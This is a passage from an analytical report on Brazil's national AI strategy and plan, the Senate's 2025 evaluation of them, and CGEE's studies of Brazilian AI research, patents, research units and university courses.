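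Part of this has an innocent explanation. OBIA launched publicly 37 days after the proposal, so the first target was out of date by 2025. The second was never measurable, since "continuously" sets no deadline and no number of indicators. A useful replacement might have specified how many indicators OBIA should publish by 2028, or how often it should update them. The expected impact is much harder to test, because better decisions could have many causes.

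The same thing happened to other actions. In the proposal, the target of Action 26 was to train 115,000 federal employees, 20 percent of the workforce, by 2026, with R$7.5 million. The final text mentions only better services for the public and an increase in the number of employees who can work with AI, without specifying how large the increase should be.

The ministry may not have abandoned the original figures. A second, undated presentation, also by Valadares and titled *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, still gives targets and budgets for the training actions. Action 19, for example, was to train 20,000 professionals in its first year and 30,000 in its second, with a budget of R$150 million over the whole period. Readers who want to check the government's progress against these figures have to find them in the slides, because the plan itself does not include them.

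### The Senate evaluation

The December 2025 evaluation was part of a yearly exercise in which Senate committees choose policies to review. Its rapporteur was Marcos Pontes, an opposition senator who had been science minister when MCTI issued the EBIA. He was evaluating both the strategy his own ministry had issued and his successors' plan.

The Senado Federal evaluation treats the two documents as one national policy, with the EBIA as its strategy and the PBIA as the means of carrying it out. The evaluators used nine criteria, each with several questions, from a framework that Senate staff wrote in 2015. They answered the questions by analysing the two documents, related legislation (especially the AI bill) and testimony from public hearings in 2025. They graded each criterion in words rather than numbers.

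| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Plans and objectives | Partly met |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Partly met |
| Institutional and legal basis | Partly met |
| Participation | Partly met |
| Organizational capacity and resources | Partly met |
| Budget planning and management | Partly met |
| Coordination and coherence | Partly met |
| Risk management and internal control | Insufficiently met |
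| Accountability | Partly met |

The most serious finding for monitoring was the lack of a baseline, meaning figures that describe the situation before the policy began. To show that the PBIA increased the number of AI specialists, for instance, the government needs to know how many there were in 2024 and how fast the number was already growing. The evaluators wrote that it would also have to separate the plan's effect from other causes, with methods such as controlled experiments.

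They also found no formal set of key indicators, no calendar for measuring them, and no clear assignment of who collects the data, checks it and acts on it. They could find no published list of the policy's budget lines, nor a public dashboard linking spending to targets and results. In their view, information that nobody is responsible for using may have no effect on decisions.

The evaluators gave risk management their worst assessment. The two documents acknowledge ethical, regulatory and operational risks, but the evaluators found no systematic method for managing them, no stress tests and no contingency plans for critical failures. They also found no public records of incidents or of how agencies had resolved them. They considered these gaps especially dangerous in health, social assistance and education, where a faulty system can affect people's rights.

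The criticism of the targets is only partly fair. The evaluators wrote that the policy lacked quantified goals with deadlines, and the final text's entries for Actions 26 and 52 do lack them. But the 2024 proposal had such goals for many actions, and the ministry was still using some of them. The evaluators also did not discuss CGEE's dashboard or the progress indicators on OBIA's site, although Penna had listed the dashboard in his slides for the October hearing.

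The method is also limited because a review of documents can show that a plan lacks a baseline, but not whether its projects work. At the October hearing, the evidence on results came from the ministries, banks and agencies responsible for them. The evaluation is strongest on the plan's design, where anyone can check the findings against the text.

Pontes's report ends with six recommendations for the president. The first is a national dashboard of AI indicators, with public, up-to-date figures broken down by region, subject and population group. The others are multi-year funding for the AI research centres, training in the regions with less capacity, a permanent interministerial body to coordinate the policy, rules on algorithmic audits and impact assessments, and incentives for companies that meet ethical and technical standards.

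CIT Digital already resembles the proposed coordinating body. The evaluators objected that the existing arrangements had no clear power to veto decisions, settle conflicts between ministries or make funding conditional on common standards. CIT Digital is an advisory committee, so it would need a stronger mandate to do any of this.

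## CGEE's own studies of AI and its Digital Technologies Observatory

CGEE seems to have published little foresight on AI before 2025. It worked on revising the EBIA in 2023 and 2024, but this was policy drafting and produced no separate study. Its other government work in those years covered related subjects. MCTI commissioned CGEE to evaluate Padis, the federal support programme for the semiconductor industry, and the communications ministry commissioned it to update a national connectivity map.

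CGEE had tools for studying a research field. Its older observatory, OCTI, covers science and technology in general. In slides on the platform, CGEE described two large collections of data about papers, which it analyses as networks that link papers with similar content.

### The Digital Technologies Observatory

The OTD covers only digital technologies. Penna told the Senate that it gathers information on the state of these technologies in Brazil for policymakers, companies, academics and the public, and supports the design and evaluation of policy. Its tools are a panel of indicators, bibliometric analysis, technical reports, policy tracking, and a map of research laboratories and institutions. The OTD's AI work has concentrated on who researches and patents AI, while OBIA mostly publishes survey data on who uses it.

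Penna's slides also list CGEE's support for the PBIA, including the monitoring dashboard, among the OTD's activities, so the team that studies Brazilian AI also works on the government's plan for it.

The OTD's main AI product is the March 2025 study *The Brazilian Landscape of Science, Technology, and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. That year CGEE also published a report in Portuguese on the science of AI, *Panorama Científico das Tecnologias Digitais: Inteligência Artificial*. In May 2026 it published a mapping of university courses, written with MCTI and the National Scientific Computing Laboratory (LNCC).

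### The March 2025 study

The Dutch diplomatic mission in Brazil commissioned the study. According to Netherlands and You's *Netherlands Innovation Attaché Network*, Dutch diplomats there promote cooperation between governments, companies and research institutes, which the two countries formalized in a 2011 memorandum. Their role helps to explain the study's emphasis on possible partnerships. In *Brazil is yet to fully explore commercial use of AI, specialist says*, Nascimento (2025) reported for the state news agency that Penna, who co-wrote the study, said its aim was to "open Brazil's doors to the world". Penna argued that Brazil and the European Union had similar problems because both were trying to catch up with China and the United States.

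In the longer Portuguese version of the article, Nascimento (2025) quotes Penna calling the study an independent report that confirmed the PBIA's potential. The commission came from outside the Brazilian government, but Penna had supervised CGEE's team on the PBIA, so the study is weak evidence that the plan was good.

The study counts publications, patents and research units. The publication count uses Web of Science, a commercial database of academic papers, and includes every AI paper with at least one author at a Brazilian institution. The patent count covers applications filed at Brazil's patent office, INPI, between 2000 and 2024. The OTD counted research units by mapping organizations working on AI-related topics. Penna's slides list these sources but not the search terms used to identify AI papers and patents, or the minimum activity required for a laboratory to count as a unit.

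### Publications

Brazil ranked 15th in the world for AI publications over 2000–2022, a ranking led by China, the United States and Japan. It ranked first in Latin America, ahead of Mexico (25th) and Colombia (50th). Brazilian authors contributed to 1.6 percent of the world's AI papers and 46 percent of the region's. The first Brazilian dissertation on AI dates from 1971, but publications grew fastest after 2014.

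In 2023 alone, Brazil ranked 20th. Penna blamed the pandemic for the slowdown and pointed to 2013–2022, when Brazil ranked 13th. But the pandemic affected research everywhere, so it explains a lower rank only if it hurt Brazil more than its competitors. The comparison is also uneven because a rank over 23 years reflects a country's whole record and can stay high long after others have overtaken it in annual output. Brazil could have been slipping for several years before 2023, and only annual ranks would show when the decline began.

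Other data suggest that the drop in output was real. In *Mapeamento dos Cursos Superiores em Inteligência Artificial no Brasil (2025-2026)*, a study of university courses, Freitas, Penna and colleagues (2026) counted the academic work of Brazil's postgraduate computing programmes. The total rose from 9,029 items in 2013 to 13,404 in 2021, fell by about 16 percent by 2023, and recovered only to 12,187 in 2024. These figures cover all of computing, so they can't show how much of the drop was in AI.

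Brazil also publishes less on AI than its overall research output would suggest. In the transcript from the Senado Federal, Penna compared its 1.6 percent of AI papers with its 1.8 percent of papers in all fields. Dividing the first share by the second gives a simple measure of specialization:

1.6 / 1.8 ≈ 0.89

A value of 1 would mean that Brazil's share of AI research matched its share of all research. Brazil's value of 0.89 is about 11 percent lower. Penna concluded that Brazilian AI research was below its potential.

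All of these numbers depend on what counts as AI. A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" would miss a paper that only mentions neural networks, while a broad list of terms would bring in a lot of ordinary statistics and engineering. CGEE seems to have chosen a broad definition. It identified five research areas: machine learning, the environment, engineering, health, and optimization and computational methods. The last is one of the two largest and includes simulation and logistics, some of which many researchers would call operations research.

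Web of Science also has gaps in its coverage of AI. It is strongest in established journals, mostly in English, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences or as preprints. Papers in Portuguese are more likely to be missing. The same gaps affect other countries, so it is hard to know whether they raise or lower Brazil's rank.

The rule that one Brazilian author is enough also favours countries that collaborate internationally. A paper with ten authors, one of whom works in Brazil, adds a full point to the Brazilian count. Under fractional counting, which divides each paper among its authors, it would add a tenth of a point. Growth in international collaboration, which the study lists as an opportunity for Brazil, can therefore raise the country's total even if Brazilians do no more research.

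Finally, the rank measures quantity. The published results include no citation figures, which would give at least a rough idea of how much other researchers used the work. Rankings by quantity and by citations can differ considerably. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) found that China ranked first worldwide in number of patents, while the United States ranked first in patent citations. The 15th place is good evidence that Brazil has a sizeable AI research community, but little evidence of whether its results are important.

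### Research units

The OTD counted 144 research units working on AI-related topics. The largest group, 30 units, works on industry and manufacturing. Another 25 work on health, 20 on corporate and management applications, and 15 on mobility and logistics. The rest cover fields such as education, agriculture and energy.

Five states have most of the units: São Paulo has 41, Amazonas 22, Rio de Janeiro 14, Minas Gerais 13 and Pernambuco 10. Their combined share is

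(41 + 22 + 14 + 13 + 10) / 144 = 100 / 144 ≈ 69%

The other 21 states and the Federal District share the remaining 44 units. Surprisingly, Amazonas has more than half as many units as São Paulo. Penna attributed this to the free trade zone in Manaus, where manufacturers receive tax breaks.

However, a count of units doesn't measure capacity. A laboratory with five researchers and an institute with 200 each count as one, and Penna's figures include neither staff nor budgets. The map is useful for finding possible partners, as a foreign embassy would want to do, but it can't show that Amazonas does half as much AI research as São Paulo.

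### Patents

None of the 25 organizations with the most AI patent filings at INPI is a Brazilian-owned company. Philips and Qualcomm lead and together account for 6 percent of the total. The others include electronics, telecommunications, pharmaceutical and car companies.

The two largest totals on Penna's chart, presumably those of Philips and Qualcomm, are 752 and 559. If these 1,311 filings are 6 percent of the total, there were about 22,000 AI filings in all. The 25 organizations together account for 4,451, or about a fifth. Multinationals may well hold much of the rest too, but the chart alone isn't enough to establish that.

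Universities are the leading Brazilian applicants, starting with the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), the University of São Paulo and Unicamp. Health is the most common field. Petrobras, Embraer and Vale are among the companies on the list. CGEE also counted Samsung's local subsidiary as Brazilian because it is headquartered in Brazil, a choice Penna acknowledged was open to dispute.

A count by the research consultancy Nexus (2025) seems to show the opposite, with Brazilians making up 59.8 percent of AI patent applicants. Both results could be right if hundreds of Brazilian applicants each file one or two patents while a few multinationals file hundreds. *Owning the Intelligence* describes this pattern globally, with most applicants being domestic firms but multinationals holding most of the granted patents. Still, the two Brazilian counts probably cover different patents, since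 the leading foreign countries in the Nexus count are the United States, China and South Korea, whereas the largest filer in CGEE's is Dutch.

Penna used patents as an indicator of technological development, which works better for the universities than for the multinationals. A multinational files in Brazil to protect a product it may sell there, even if it did all the research abroad. Penna acknowledges this in the slides by treating foreign filings as a sign of Brazil's appeal as a market. A filing is also only an application, which INPI may reject.

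The more useful finding is that Brazilian companies are weak. Penna told senators that universities shouldn't have to turn research into products, because that is a company's job and would overload the universities. He wanted better ways to transfer technology, with royalties and shared intellectual property. In health, he suggested combining research funding with purchases by the public health system, so that a company developing an AI product would have a likely customer.

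### Strengths, weaknesses and directions

The study summarizes the state of Brazilian AI in four groups:

- **Strengths:** a comprehensive policy framework, a strong academic base, and distinctive capabilities in health and energy.
- **Weaknesses:** the concentration of research in a few regions, and the gap between research output and patents.
- **Opportunities:** growing international collaboration, and AI applications in strategic sectors.
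- **Challenges:** the loss of AI specialists to other countries, and dependence on foreign hardware and infrastructure.

The counts support both weaknesses. The first strength is more doubtful, because having a policy is different from having one that works.

Penna described a path in which Brazil would deepen its AI capabilities in particular sectors in the medium term and, in the long term, gain global influence in the areas where it is competitive and in AI governance. He named four conditions: carrying out the PBIA, turning research into commercial applications, spreading research to more regions, and building mutually beneficial partnerships abroad.

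This is more a policy direction than foresight. Neither stage has a date, and Penna gave no probability that Brazil would reach either. He also described only a desirable future. A set of scenarios could have included one in which Brazilian companies can no longer buy advanced chips, or one in which foreign models become too cheap to compete with.

The presentation also leaves out the possibility that AI will change quickly. Rapid gains in capability could affect nearly every conclusion, including which skills are scarce and whether a national language model is worth building. Most of the dangers it discusses are to Brazil's AI sector, such as losing specialists. It mentions ethics and governance, but not severe risks from AI, such as large-scale cyberattacks or systems that escape human control.

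The Dutch mission had asked for a landscape of Brazilian AI, so describing the present was reasonable. The larger gap is that CGEE has not published a foresight study to go with that description.

### The mapping of university courses

CGEE's newest AI study on record maps higher education programs in AI. MCTI's *Mapping of Higher Education Programs in Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (2025–2026)* (2026) dates the study to 21 May 2026. MCTI requested it, and CGEE and LNCC's AI institute took part. When the partners began the survey in October 2025, they wanted to use it to monitor the PBIA, according to IIA-LNCC's *Survey on AI Courses* (2025).

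Freitas and colleagues first sent AI research centres and groups a questionnaire about courses, infrastructure and graduates' jobs, but the published figures come from official registers. For undergraduate courses and specializations, they used the education ministry's register of active courses in February 2026. They selected undergraduate courses with "artificial intelligence" or "data science" in the title. For master's and doctoral courses, they used data from Capes, the federal agency that evaluates postgraduate education, and mainly looked for programmes with "computing" in the name.

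| Type of course | Courses | In São Paulo | States with none* | Main format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's in AI or data science | 76 | 20 | 8 | 85.5% in person |
| Technologist degree in AI or data science (two to three years) | 126 | 46 | 9 | 72.2% online |
| Specialization in AI or data science | 1,616 | 350 | 0 | 85.8% online |
| Master's or doctorate in computing | 118 | 27 | 6 | – |

*Including the Federal District.

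The 202 undergraduate courses are at 153 institutions, mostly in the Southeast and South. Acre, Amapá, Rondônia and Roraima, all in the North, have none. These figures may exaggerate the regional gap, since a student in Acre can take an online course from a college in São Paulo. Private institutions dominate in the richer regions, while in the North 75 percent of the institutions offering these courses are federal.

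Two of the OTD's five research hubs, Amazonas and Pernambuco, have no bachelor's degree in AI or data science. Amazonas also has no master's or doctoral course in the count, despite its 22 research units. Selecting courses by name may partly explain these gaps, because it could miss programmes titled "informatics", as PUC-Rio's pioneering master's course of 1968 was.

Freitas and colleagues also compared AI and computer science degrees at five public universities, one in each region. The computer science students took a single compulsory introduction to AI. The AI students went on to take a series of courses in subjects such as machine learning and neural networks. They also studied more statistics and less about operating systems and computer networks. The comparison did not cover what either group learned about ethics or safety.

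The mapping is less useful for monitoring the PBIA. The register has no creation date for 38.2 percent of the bachelor's courses and 29.4 percent of the technologist courses, so it can't show how many opened after the plan began. It records authorized places, but not how many students fill them. An education ministry official told the Senate that 8,104 undergraduate places in AI and related fields had been created in 2024, against 5,000 planned in the PBIA. The number of new specialists will depend on how many students enrol and graduate.

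The quality of the undergraduate courses is also uncertain, because 122 of them had no ministry grade yet. The other 80 all scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

Completion is a bigger concern. In Brazil, 38 percent of students who start science and technology degrees finish them, compared with about 58 percent in OECD countries. Freitas and colleagues cite figures showing that about 1.8 million students were enrolled in information technology degrees in 2023 and that fewer than 5 percent of them graduated that year. This is not a completion rate, because most students on multi-year courses would not be due to graduate that year and enrolment had been growing quickly.

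The mapping estimates that Brazil needs about 1.08 million specialists, by applying an OECD estimate that about 1 percent of workers need advanced AI skills to Brazil's workforce of 108.5 million. The calculation assumes that the same share applies to Brazil. It does not specify a date or account for how AI tools that write software might change the demand for people who build AI systems.
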